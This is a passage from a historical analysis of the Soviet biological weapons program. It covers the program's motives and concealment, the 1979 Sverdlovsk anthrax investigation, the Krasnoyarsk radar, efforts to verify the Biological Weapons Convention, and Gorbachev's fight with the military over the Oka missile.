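Zilinskas adds to these answers by considering the kinds of war the General Staff planned for. Biological weapons had the clearest role in an all-out nuclear exchange with the United States. Soviet planners expected to come out of such a war worse off than the Americans, and epidemics among the American survivors would have reduced the difference. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), a report on the history the two men wrote together, presents this as the Soviet plan for all-out war.

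But the known weapons could not have struck the continental United States outside Alaska. According to Leitenberg, the military's aircraft systems lacked the range, and nobody finished the missile version that Alibek described. Leitenberg concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and its periphery, where NATO had its forces, or in China. A significant proportion of the scientists also named China when asked.

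Alibek's story of the missile plan is at least detailed. Alibek and Handelman write that three General Staff colonels met Alibek in Moscow late in the winter of 1988 to work out how long it would take to prepare biological warheads for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago came up as targets in later meetings. Alibek says that planners had never before considered the SS-18 for this purpose. If he is right, they were still looking for a way to attack many American cities at once more than fifteen years after the expansion began.

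Using the weapons in Europe makes better military sense. Zilinskas describes a large war with limited use of nuclear weapons. Biological weapons would have disabled the defenders of airfields, ports and supply depots well behind the front, leaving the facilities intact for advancing Soviet troops. Aircraft could have reached those targets. But this is his reconstruction, and no Soviet war plan of this kind has come to light. The scenario also doesn't fit well with the program's enormous production capacity, which he and Leitenberg associate with a much bigger war.

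The biological weapons also could not have deterred anybody, because an enemy has to know about a weapon to fear retaliation with it, and the Soviet government denied having any. Danilevich said that Soviet chemical weapons were a secondary means, held for retaliation, and that Moscow built them partly because it could not concede superiority to the Americans in that field. Those reasons did not carry over to biological weapons, because the American stockpile was gone and there was nothing to match or retaliate against. The program could count as a defensive measure only if Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were lying about having given up their weapons.

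### The belief that America was cheating

"We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek and Handelman write. Soviet specialists noticed that an army medical unit had stayed at Fort Detrick, the center of the old American program in Maryland, and seemed to grow every year. They also read in the American press that some prominent Americans doubted their own government. The unit worked on defense, which the treaty allows, but Biopreparat's staff knew from their own institutes how easily a medical laboratory could serve as cover for weapons work.

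Some Soviet officials had an early chance to look for themselves in August 1972, when the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four around former weapons buildings that the National Cancer Institute was taking over. Petrovsky complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. The *Science* reporter Nicholas Wade pointed out that the conversion had hardly begun, so the Russians saw things much as the Army had left them.

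American publications may have added to the suspicion. In November 1970 a US Army staff college journal ran a lead article on the possibility of weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. An article like that in a Soviet military journal would almost always have had official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet readers assumed the same of the American one. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons", citing Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970. The 1963 document, at least, dated from a time when the American program was legal and the United States had not yet claimed to have closed it.

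The US government also planted the idea directly. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. Leitenberg says other government agencies did not know about these messages. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the operation had stopped by the middle of that year.

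The title of Garthoff's article refers to Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) who secretly worked for the Americans and was one of the channels. Lobster's *Cold War Stories* describes a similar operation involving chemical weapons. In 1959 the FBI arranged for an Army sergeant named Cassidy to meet a Soviet naval attaché, then ran him as a double agent for two decades. His false reports were supposed to lead Soviet chemists into dead ends. The Lobster article relays the argument that they instead spurred the Soviets to develop deadlier chemical and biological agents.

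Garthoff argued that the biological deception also mattered, and the timing supports him. The false messages went out from late 1969 to the middle of 1971. Ovchinnikov was probably writing his memorandum during that period, and the leadership approved the expansion soon afterwards, if Leitenberg's date is right. Ending the operation did not retract what the double agent had already said. But the 1967 decree supports Garthoff less than it may seem to, because the United States really did have a large biological program that year, and Soviet intelligence did not need to be deceived to be alarmed by it.

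Leitenberg concluded that the deception had no effect on the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers never mention it, and he heard no evidence of an effect when he interviewed former members of the Politburo's staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists from the program. Neither point is decisive. The papers begin in 1986, and he concedes that they don't help answer the question. Few, if any, of the people he interviewed had probably seen secret intelligence reports on biological weapons in 1970 and 1971. He was also more cautious in the 2012 history he wrote with Zilinskas, which called the operation "a horrendous mistake", according to FAS, and said that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

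"Reinforced" is probably the right word, because the Soviet Union had a biological program four decades before the deception began, and its scientists had their own reasons for wanting a bigger one. A report from a trusted agent would still have helped Smirnov argue against the doubters, but nobody has shown that he saw one.

Soviet officials also exaggerated the American threat on their own. Zilinskas writes that the GRU often gave the General Staff vastly inflated figures for American forces, and that the General Staff passed them to the Politburo to win money for projects it favored. Fedorov (1995), a Russian chemist, makes the accusation more bluntly in *We Were Preparing for an All-Out Chemical War*. He wrote that people in the weapons complex discovered in the late 1960s how "lucrative" it was to frighten the old men in the Politburo with talk of an imminent secret attack. Memoranda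 flooded the Central Committee, he said, and decrees followed, with the August 1967 decree among the earliest. His article was a newspaper polemic, mainly about chemical weapons, and it quoted none of the memoranda, but the process he describes is much like the one in Zilinskas's account.

### The search for an American program

By 1990 Alibek needed facts about the American program, because Western governments were accusing the Soviet Union of running its own. Alibek and Handelman describe a meeting in the Kremlin that spring with two generals, one from the KGB and one from the GRU. Alibek asked for the names and locations of any American facilities created in the past twenty years, with their commanders, weapons and tests. A few weeks later the generals named an animal quarantine center off Long Island, an Illinois plant abandoned as a weapons site in the 1950s, and a few other places he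 already knew were inactive. Alibek says this shook him, because he had always assumed the United States had a program. Leitenberg also concludes that Soviet intelligence never found one.

In December 1991 Alibek went to see American sites for himself, as part of a delegation of thirteen Soviet officers, scientists and diplomats. They were returning a visit that an American and British team had made to Soviet sites in January. Before they left, a GRU officer showed them satellite photographs of suspicious structures at the American sites, including what looked like a test chamber at Fort Detrick. Yuri Kalinin, the general who ran Biopreparat, told one of the scientists to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons".

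The supposed test chamber was a shed full of road salt, and the colonel leading the military group tasted some to make sure. At Dugway, a proving ground in Utah, the layout worried Alibek because it resembled his old plant in Kazakhstan, but the doors were rusty and only a dozen or so technicians worked there. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the Army had once made biological weapons, he found a notebook from 1973 on a dusty floor. Another officer stopped the bus there to climb a water tower and found that it was an ordinary one. The last stop was a vaccine institute in Pennsylvania. By the end Alibek was convinced that the Americans had no offensive program, though some of the officers were not.

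According to Alibek and Handelman, Kalinin and the Biopreparat scientist Grigory Shcherbakov attached a summary to the delegation's ten-page report, claiming that the visit had proved the existence of an American weapons program. A suspicious officer could reasonably have said only that four sites proved little about a country the size of the United States. The report went to the Kremlin with a recommendation from the 15th Directorate that offensive research should continue. Alibek resigned from Biopreparat over it. He is the only source for the summary, and he loathed Kalinin by then, so the wording may have been less brazen than he remembered. The recommendation is easier to believe, because it matches the advice the program's military chiefs gave Yeltsin in January 1992.

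Alibek came to think that the most senior Soviet officials must have known all along that there was no serious American program after 1969. He reasoned that Soviet intelligence was too good to have missed the truth. This argument is not strong, because a very good intelligence service can still spend little effort disproving what its military customers want to hear. The poor answers Alibek got in 1990 also suggest that nobody had asked such questions for years.

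Alibek's own case also shows how hard it is to tell honest fear from convenient fear. He owed his career to the belief that America was cheating, and he seems to have held it sincerely until he was able to check. Smirnov may have been just as sincere in 1971, when the American buildings were only starting to empty and a double agent was reporting that the work went on. Whether someone changed his mind when the evidence changed is a better test of sincerity than whether he gained from the fear. The men who wrote to the Kremlin after the 1991 visit do badly on that test. We can't apply it to Brezhnev, because nothing shows that he ever asked for proof, and most of the people who could have given it to him worked for the services that wanted the weapons.

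## The view that the treaty made cheating cheap

Western governments also had no proof for most of the 1970s and 1980s that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons, though they suspected it. A third explanation for the program's survival is that a government that broke the BWC ran little risk that anyone would prove it, and little risk of punishment if someone did. On this view, those odds matter more than the motives of Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and Brezhnev. The treaty had no inspectors, negotiators had dropped the investigation procedure in the British draft, and Moscow could veto any inquiry in the Security Council.

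This view explains the program's survival better than its origin. A low risk of getting caught does not make a country want a weapon, and no one has shown that Britain or the United States restarted their own programs under the same unverified treaty. But if the view is right, a Soviet violation that outsiders could see should have ended sooner than one they could not. The 1980s offer a rough test, because the Soviet Union was also violating another arms treaty then, with a building too large to hide.

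### How the program stayed hidden

Biopreparat's cover worked well because much of it was true. Smithson (2025), who visited 16 former Soviet weapons sites and interviewed more than a hundred of their scientists, writes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that many Biopreparat facilities also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some of them for export. Anyone who checked whether such a plant produced medicine would have found that it did.

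The ministries involved kept the weapons work in separate directorates with their own planning committees. The Ministry of Trade secretly bought equipment and laboratory animals. The Ministry of Justice had special courts, judges and lawyers for legal matters at the weapons sites, so ordinary judges never had to hear these cases.

Relying on mobilization capacity left less evidence to find. A large stockpile needs storage, guards and transport, and the treaty plainly forbids it, while a standby plant can pass for a drug factory with spare capacity. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, one of the biggest plants, an analyst could recognize the bunkers in overhead photographs but could not tell from the outside of the production buildings what they were for. Alibek claimed that some plants also kept producing, to maintain stocks for weapons on standby. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded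 that he exaggerated the amounts, so it is unclear how much finished material an inspector could have found.

Managers also kept most of the staff from knowing what they were working on. Smithson describes four levels of access. New scientists, recruited from the best universities, took seemingly ordinary research jobs. They were not supposed to talk to people in the next laboratory, and the unusual security at nearby buildings added to their suspicion that the research was for weapons. Those who reached the second level learned that the work was secret and military, but their superiors told them it was purely for defense against an aggressive American program. They learned that it was offensive only at the third level, and heard about particular weapons only at the fourth. They signed a secrecy agreement each time they were told more. A defector from the second level could have sincerely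 told the West that the Soviet Union was only defending itself.

People with objections had nowhere to take them. The KGB watched the staff constantly, censors read everything before publication, and only a handful of trusted scientists could travel abroad. Pasechnik was one of them, and he defected while abroad.

The best cover stories came from the treaty, which allows medical and defensive work. In the early 1990s, when Russian journalists asked about the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, its officials said they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine in 1979. Some of the staff may have been doing so. The institutes that expected Western visitors in 1991 similarly had employees memorize an innocent account and hide whatever they could move.

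### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

The secrecy came closest to failing in April 1979, when people in southern Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Urals, began dying of anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) is the most thorough account. The British Foreign Office had explained its draft treaty to Meselson, a Harvard biologist, in 1969.

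Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to an American intelligence report of March 1980, which Smithson summarizes, this story emerged about ten days after the accident, when a district epidemiologist gave it to doctors in the local hospitals. The story was plausible because anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city had just died of it. Posters warned residents against uninspected meat, and officials stopped vehicles on the roads into the city and burned the meat they found. But fire crews also washed down trees and the outsides of buildings, which is hard to explain if meat was the source.

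News of the outbreak reached the Western press early in 1980. That March, while BWC members were in Geneva for their first review of the treaty, the US government asked Moscow for an explanation and made its suspicions public. The *New York Times* had the story on its front page on 19 March 1980, although Smithson dates the first public American questions to 1982. The intelligence report relied on four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician who had talked to colleagues treating the victims and described symptoms that did not fit infection through food or the skin. Moscow repeated the meat story and had it published in Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals. Washington never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would have blocked it.

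Many Western scientists did not know whom to believe. In 1981 the Reagan administration had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in Southeast Asia, and Meselson and other scientists had argued persuasively that the alleged toxin, called "yellow rain", was bee droppings. In 1986 Meselson renewed his requests to investigate in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet authorities invited him to Moscow to meet four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them came to the United States in 1988, nine years after the outbreak, and reported 96 cases, 79 from eating meat and 17 skin infections, with 64 deaths, all among the 79. Meselson and three of his later co-authors attended those meetings and thought the doctors had made a plausible case for what was in fact a cover story, though they wanted more evidence.

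Nobody could test it properly until the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson's team worked in the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the cases from the Russian government's list of 68 dead, compiled to compensate families, the names on gravestones in a special section of a cemetery, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The team also visited households and asked relatives, friends and survivors where each patient had lived and worked. The final table contained 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

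The researchers knew where 66 of the 77 people, some of them survivors, lived and worked. They mapped where each of the 66 had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven fell inside a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19, the military laboratory, to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip, bringing the total to 60.

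The cases of five army reservists helped narrow down the date of exposure. They lived and worked in other parts of the city, but relatives and friends remembered that they had attended classes that week at an army base next to the laboratory, and one family had a diary that confirmed it. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening, so they probably breathed in the anthrax during the day, on that Monday or soon after.

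The team then compared the map with weather records from the city's airport. Between the reservists' arrival and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from early morning until evening. It blew that way in fewer than 2 percent of the readings for the rest of the month. The livestock deaths that had made the meat story believable occurred in six villages further along the same line, downwind of Compound 19 and up to 50 kilometers from the laboratory.

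Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory on 2 April. They could not say what the staff had been working on or what had gone wrong. Alibek, who was not there, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. American intelligence had been right about the source but had assumed an explosion. Its estimate of the quantity released, published in 1986, was thousands of times higher than the top of the range in the 1994 study.

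The gap in the findings matters because the BWC allows vaccine research, so an accident in a legal laboratory could in principle have killed the same people. Boris Yeltsin, the region's party chief in 1979, was Russia's president by 1992, and a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted military work was the cause. Even with that help, the scientists could prove that Soviet officials had lied about the outbreak but not that the Soviet Union had breached the treaty.

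But their method worked without anyone entering Compound 19. It needed patients' addresses and workplaces, some interviews and weather reports, all of which were available in the summer of 1979. An international team with the right to visit the city could probably have disproved the meat story within months. Moscow escaped exposure for thirteen years because nobody had that right, and the difficulty of telling one kind of laboratory from another contributed little.

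### What Western intelligence knew before October 1989

Apart from Sverdlovsk, Western agencies had only fragmentary evidence. German files captured after the Second World War had pointed to the island in the Aral Sea as a test site, and aerial photographs from 1957 showed towers, security and what looked like military buildings. But a 1965 American report did not classify the island as a biological test site, partly because the layout was smaller and less distinct than that of American proving grounds. By 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had gone no further than calling the island a "candidate".

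In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military doubted the value of biological weapons and kept some mainly for retaliation. This estimate informed Nixon's decision to give up the American program. Smithson writes that the CIA was far off the mark. That is true of the program of the 1980s, but the estimate looks more accurate for 1969, because Domaradskij remembered the same doubts among Soviet commanders. It became badly wrong about two years later, when the Soviet leadership approved the program's expansion, and American intelligence was slow to find out.

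By the mid-1980s, American analysts had linked at least seven military facilities to the program, identified the supervisory role of the council on molecular biology where Smirnov had a seat, and concluded from Soviet publications that scientists were trying to alter pathogens genetically. All of this was correct, but few people trusted it. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, said that the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" and too often went beyond the evidence. Diplomats could hardly base an accusation on conclusions that he doubted.

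They largely missed Biopreparat, or at least its size. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, writes that Pasechnik revealed an enormous organization behind the civilian cover. Pasechnik's account also contradicted a common assumption in London and Washington that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. The Foreign Office had reasoned similarly in 1969, when it worried about poor countries rather than Moscow.

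That assumption and similar ones persisted after Pasechnik defected. After Alibek reached the United States in 1992, an Army scientist dismissed some of what he said about Soviet research as "sheer fantasy", and others could not see why any military would want such weapons. Popov, the former weapons scientist, said that American intelligence officials did not question him until eight years after he arrived. Western analysts had too little evidence, but they also tended to reject the evidence they got, and inspections would have solved only the first problem.

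### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed six weeks after the BWC, limited defenses against long-range missiles. It let each side build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outward, because a large radar deep inside the country might also help guide defensive missiles.

In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. Few people believed this, because the structure closely resembled an early-warning radar that the Soviet Union was legally building at Pechora, in the north. Former Soviet officials have since said that planners chose Krasnoyarsk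 largely because a legal site in the far north would have cost more.

The United States repeatedly raised the radar in meetings and eventually refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until Moscow dealt with it. In 1987 the Soviet government let three American congressmen tour the unfinished building. In September 1989 it agreed to take the radar down without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, which he compared in size to an Egyptian pyramid, had violated the treaty. Demolition followed. Pasechnik defected that October, and over the following year Shevardnadze's ministry continued to deny the biological weapons program.

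Visibility clearly explains part of the difference. The Americans could photograph the radar, and anyone with a map and a copy of the treaty could see that it was in the wrong place, whatever its designers intended. A biological institute could look legitimate and still be illegal because of the purpose of its work.

But the radar was visible for six years before Moscow admitted anything. For the first four years, the photographs led only to a cover story and continued construction, much as the deaths in Sverdlovsk led to the story about meat. The outcome changed when Gorbachev wanted an arms treaty that the Americans would not sign while the radar stood. The radar was also easy to give up, because it was a single unfinished building of doubtful military value and his predecessors had chosen the site. The biological program had dozens of facilities and tens of thousands of employees, and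 confessing to it would have been far more shameful.

Sverdlovsk was visible too, in the sense that the whole world knew people had died there. But the Soviet government had an innocent explanation for Sverdlovsk that informed outsiders could believe, and it had none for Krasnoyarsk. This seems to have mattered more than whether a satellite could see the violation. If so, a treaty can make cheating riskier without making everything visible, provided that it draws its limits where a violator would have trouble inventing a good excuse. The BWC's limit depends on the purpose of the work, which is where excuses are easiest to find.

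### Whether inspectors could have told the difference

Many governments have concluded that nobody can verify compliance with the BWC, even with inspectors. The same equipment can make vaccines, cheese, beer and weapons. Biological plants look ordinary from outside, and Smithson concedes that it is barely easier to tell peaceful work from military work inside them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds that staff can clean a laboratory quickly and that companies fear that inspections would expose their trade secrets. If this is right, inspections in 1972 would have changed little. They might even have helped the Soviet Union by officially clearing Biopreparat.

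Smithson answers with the example of Iraq, the only country where international inspectors with wide powers have investigated a hidden biological program. She compares the Iraqi and Soviet cases in detail, and they differ greatly in scale.

| | Soviet Union | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| People in the program | About 65,000 | About 500 |
| Control | Several layers of military, academic and industrial supervision | A handful of officials close to Saddam Hussein |
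| Main motives | Competition with Western programs, and a surprise advantage | Deterring Israel and Iran, and Saddam's prestige |
| What Western intelligence made of it | Missed or discounted valid signs | Missed the main production plant |
| How outsiders confirmed it | Defectors, then visits and aid programs | UN inspections |

The bombing of Iraq in early 1991 showed how little intelligence agencies could learn from a distance. Analysts picked targets partly by looking for fences, guard towers and unusual ventilation. They missed Al Hakam, the plant Iraq had built to make biological weapons, although it stood alone in the desert under heavy guard and copied the layout of the country's main chemical weapons site. Coalition aircraft destroyed a baby milk factory that had nothing to do with the program.

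After the war, the UN Security Council sent in inspectors from the new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). Before they came, Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons and turned Al Hakam into a supposed pesticide and animal feed plant. Officials made the scientists sign a document accepting execution if they talked. Some of the inspectors still realized on the first biological inspection that the Iraqis were lying. They kept investigating until 1995, when Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. That admission came a few weeks before Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the program, defected in August and helped reveal more about it. The inspectors had Al Hakam destroyed in 1996.

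UNSCOM showed that inspectors can expose a disguised biological program, but it had advantages that a treaty is unlikely to provide. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the Security Council had ordered it to let the inspectors in. The inspectors still needed four years to get Iraq to admit to a program less than a hundredth the size of the Soviet one. The Soviet government had nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto, so it could have told inspectors to leave.

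Events in Iraq after the inspectors left in 1998 support inspections more strongly than Smithson suggests. In 2002 American intelligence declared with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological program was active and larger than before the 1991 war. Its claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories rested on one Iraqi defector. After the invasion, the Americans' own survey team found no active program. The same agencies had overlooked a real program in the 1980s, and without people on the ground they now described one that did not exist. Countries that obey the treaty can therefore also benefit from inspections, since they have no other good way to clear themselves.

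In the Soviet case, much would have depended on where the inspectors went. At the standby plants, they could have asked why a producer of medicines had hardened bunkers and far more capacity than its customers needed. Cheating would have been harder to detect in the research institutes, where a bench scientist with second-level clearance might have sincerely told them that the work was defensive. By Hoffman's account, the Western teams that visited some of the sites from 1991 left more suspicious than before. The explanations they heard did not match the buildings, although they had no sample of a finished weapon.

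The 1972 treaty probably could not have included inspections, though. Soviet governments rejected intrusive inspections on their own soil until the second half of the 1980s, and the British had given up on proper verification before the negotiations started. If the West had insisted, there would probably have been no treaty, and without one the Soviet program would have been legal. Even the British plan to investigate complaints of use might not have covered Sverdlovsk, because that was an accident in a Soviet city rather than an attack.

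### Attempts to add verification since 1991

The end of the Cold War made inspections look possible. In September 1991 the members of the BWC asked a group of experts to examine ways of checking compliance. The experts studied 21 measures and reported in 1993 that none would be enough alone, though some combinations could be useful. Formal negotiations on a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, began in 1995. By early 2001 the chairman had a full draft. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant facilities and accept some visits to them, and a new organization would have investigated suspected violations.

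The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator said that the protocol would not make cheating much easier to detect and would put American biodefense secrets and commercial information at risk. The objection had some merit, since the planned visits were much less intrusive than anything UNSCOM had done. But the Americans were also protecting secret work. That September the *New York Times* reported that US agencies had been running undisclosed biodefense projects. Officials considered the projects legal, but some outside experts thought they came too close to the treaty's limits. The protocol was never adopted, and nobody has made a comparable attempt since.

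Members submit voluntary annual reports on their laboratories and outbreaks instead of undergoing inspections. In 2025, 113 countries submitted reports, but 74 of them did not make theirs public, according to figures from the treaty's small support office cited in Georgetown Security Studies Review. A government that wants to hide a program can also leave it out of its report.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with compliance as one of seven topics. The group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Drafts from the 2025 session recommended creating another working group on verification. Two further sessions, in February and August 2026, produced only procedural reports. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*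 (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, describes measurable progress in August on a body to review new science, but continued deadlock over export controls on biological materials and technology. The last five days of talks are due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

Russia now asks for the verification that the Soviet Union refused. On 23 September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism and complained about other states' military biological work abroad, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*. A month later Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, asked the UN Secretary-General to review the rules for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, according to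 Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules date from 1989 and may well need updating. But Smithson notes that Russia has never given outsiders access to its Defense Ministry's core biological sites, so it is hard to know how seriously to take its call for verification.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Washington has published few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that such a system could compare the annual reports with budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers, and alert a human analyst to anything odd, such as a busy laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. It warns that a system working from public data would mostly scrutinize open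 countries, and could not create a right of inspection that the members have not agreed to.

Biopreparat would have been a difficult target for such a system. The Soviet budget for the program was secret, censors controlled the scientific journals, and the trade ministry disguised the program's purchases. In the 1980s American analysts did roughly what the proposal describes by hand, reading Soviet publications and correctly concluding that military geneticists were at work. Software might have helped them reach that conclusion sooner and identify more of the institutes. Moscow could still have denied their suspicions, and Smithson argues that even a useful AI system would have to be combined with on-site inspections.

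## Whether political leaders could overrule the weapons complex: Gorbachev's arms cuts, 1985 to 1991

Gorbachev gave up several military projects, including the Krasnoyarsk radar. Between 1987 and 1991 he also agreed to scrap more than 1,800 missiles, ordered the armed forces cut by half a million men and signed a treaty limiting tanks and artillery in Europe. Missiles and tanks had far more defenders than biological weapons did, since whole ministries built them and most generals had made their careers with them. If the weapons complex was too strong for any Soviet leader to overrule, it should have protected missiles and tanks too.

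Soviet leaders had the formal power to overrule the weapons complex. Legro (1989), in *Soviet crisis decision-making and the Gorbachev reforms*, pointed out that the Politburo had removed generals in the past and generals had never removed the Politburo. But he also described how little the leaders could check the military's figures for themselves. No department of the Central Committee duplicated the work of the General Staff, and civilian institutes had to take their military figures from Western publications. At the first strategic arms talks, Soviet officers reportedly did not want anyone to discuss military matters in front of their own civilian colleagues.

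### The generals' plan to abolish nuclear weapons

The boldest disarmament proposal of the Gorbachev years came from the General Staff. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, told a deputy foreign minister, Georgy Kornienko, in the spring of 1985 that he and a few experts were secretly drafting a program to eliminate all nuclear weapons. They had a draft by midsummer and waited for a good moment to present it. In November Gorbachev met President Ronald Reagan in Geneva and found that Reagan also wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons. A general took the plan to Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea, and Gorbachev put it to the Politburo in early January 1986.

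The plan had three stages. The superpowers would first halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their tactical weapons and stop testing. From 1995 they would get rid of their remaining nuclear weapons. The plan also banned weapons in space, which Reagan wanted to develop.

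Akhromeyev's officers had military reasons for proposing this. Without nuclear weapons, NATO would have had no obvious way to offset the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces. The first stage would also have removed the American Pershing II missiles, which had arrived in West Germany in late 1983. Soviet leaders believed these missiles could kill them before they could react, and Gorbachev called them "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists thought the missiles lacked the range and accuracy for that, but Soviet leaders did not believe them.

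The General Staff had also learned that nuclear weapons would ruin its own plans for a war in Europe. Soviet doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometers a day, but studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not manage even 50, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. The army expected to win a conventional war, so it had good reason to want nuclear weapons removed.

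Viktor Starodubov, a general who worked on arms control, recalled Akhromeyev reasoning that if the Americans happened to accept, the Soviet side could make full use of its conventional advantage. The drafters thought acceptance very unlikely and expected mainly to score propaganda points. Starodubov called his memoir *From Disarmament to Capitulation*, so he had a motive to make the original plan look shrewder than what followed. But Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, who was on the other side of these arguments, also came to see the plan as mostly military propaganda.

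Gorbachev took the proposal to abolish nuclear weapons more seriously than the officers who had made it. His spokesman Andrei Grachev thought he had used it to "trap" the military, because officers who had proposed abolition could hardly object to smaller cuts. This may credit Gorbachev with too much foresight, but he soon went further than the officers wanted. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Akhromeyev accepted the removal of medium-range missiles only as part of a package with strategic and space weapons. In February 1987 Yakovlev argued in a memorandum that Gorbachev needed a separate agreement on medium-range missiles soon if he wanted a bigger one before Reagan left office. The Politburo agreed the next day. Many officers thought the Soviet Union was giving in to Reagan, but at first nobody would openly oppose Gorbachev.

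### The Oka missile

The separate agreement became the INF Treaty of December 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The worst dispute over the treaty concerned the Oka, a new army missile that NATO called the SS-23. The Oka had flown only 400 kilometers in tests, so the Soviet military assumed that the treaty would not cover it.

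The Americans wanted the treaty to include the Oka missile. On 13 April 1987 Shevardnadze agreed in principle with George Shultz, the American secretary of state, that it should cover shorter-range missiles, and Gorbachev confirmed the concession the next day. Shultz had told him that if the Oka did not count, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Shultz replied "I'm weeping for you" after Gorbachev complained repeatedly that the Americans were squeezing him for concessions and not treating the Soviet Union as a great power.

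Akhromeyev normally attended every meeting on these missiles, but Gorbachev and Shevardnadze kept him out of this discussion because he and the defense minister were on record against the concession. He joined the meeting after the talk had moved on to strategic weapons, and nobody told him what Gorbachev had given away. The next day's newspapers made it look as though he had been there throughout. Shevardnadze repeated that version in his memoirs, advising his critics to ask Akhromeyev, who he said had sat next to Gorbachev during the negotiations. But according to the transcripts, only Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the veteran diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin represented the Soviet side while these missiles were being discussed, and nobody mentioned the shorter-range missiles after Akhromeyev arrived.

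Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the defense minister, protested in the Central Committee building against giving up a missile that seemed to fall outside the treaty. He called the concession a "state crime" and compared it to Khrushchev's cuts to the navy and air force. Within weeks he lost his job, officially over a separate incident. At the end of May, Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a single-engine Cessna across hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed in central Moscow. Gorbachev replaced Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, a less senior general who owed him the promotion, and the head of air defense was also fired. Savranskaya and Blanton think the flight gave Gorbachev an opening to remove opponents of the treaty. Without it, he would probably have needed a better excuse than Sokolov's objection to dismiss him.

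Gorbachev announced the concession to the Politburo on 9 July, almost three months after he had made it to Shultz. Officers kept trying to reopen the question through the summer and autumn. According to Akhromeyev's memoirs, the leadership threatened party discipline against military negotiators who criticized the decision at party meetings. The military gave way about a week before the summit at which Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty. Akhromeyev's advisers said this took six months of pressure and that some officers never signed the internal agreement.

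The Soviet Union then had to destroy all 239 of its Okas. It gave up 1,846 missiles in total under the treaty, while the United States gave up 846. The Okas were a small part of the Soviet total, but they were modern and the army was proud of them, and some officers regarded giving them up as treason.

Many Russian memoirs repeat the officers' claim that Gorbachev gave away a missile, the Oka, that the treaty did not cover. A paper from Katayev's files complicates this claim. On 16 October 1987 the Big Five, the commission that settled Soviet negotiating positions, met to discuss what to tell the Americans about the Oka's range, with Akhromeyev due to present the item. The reference sheet attached to the agenda gave the missile's actual capability as up to 600 kilometers "with modification Oka-U". The sheet recommended not telling the Americans and continuing to describe the Oka as a 400-kilometer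 missile. Since Gorbachev had already given it up, the sheet suggested lowering the treaty's threshold to 400 kilometers, which would also have covered a planned American missile, the Lance-2.

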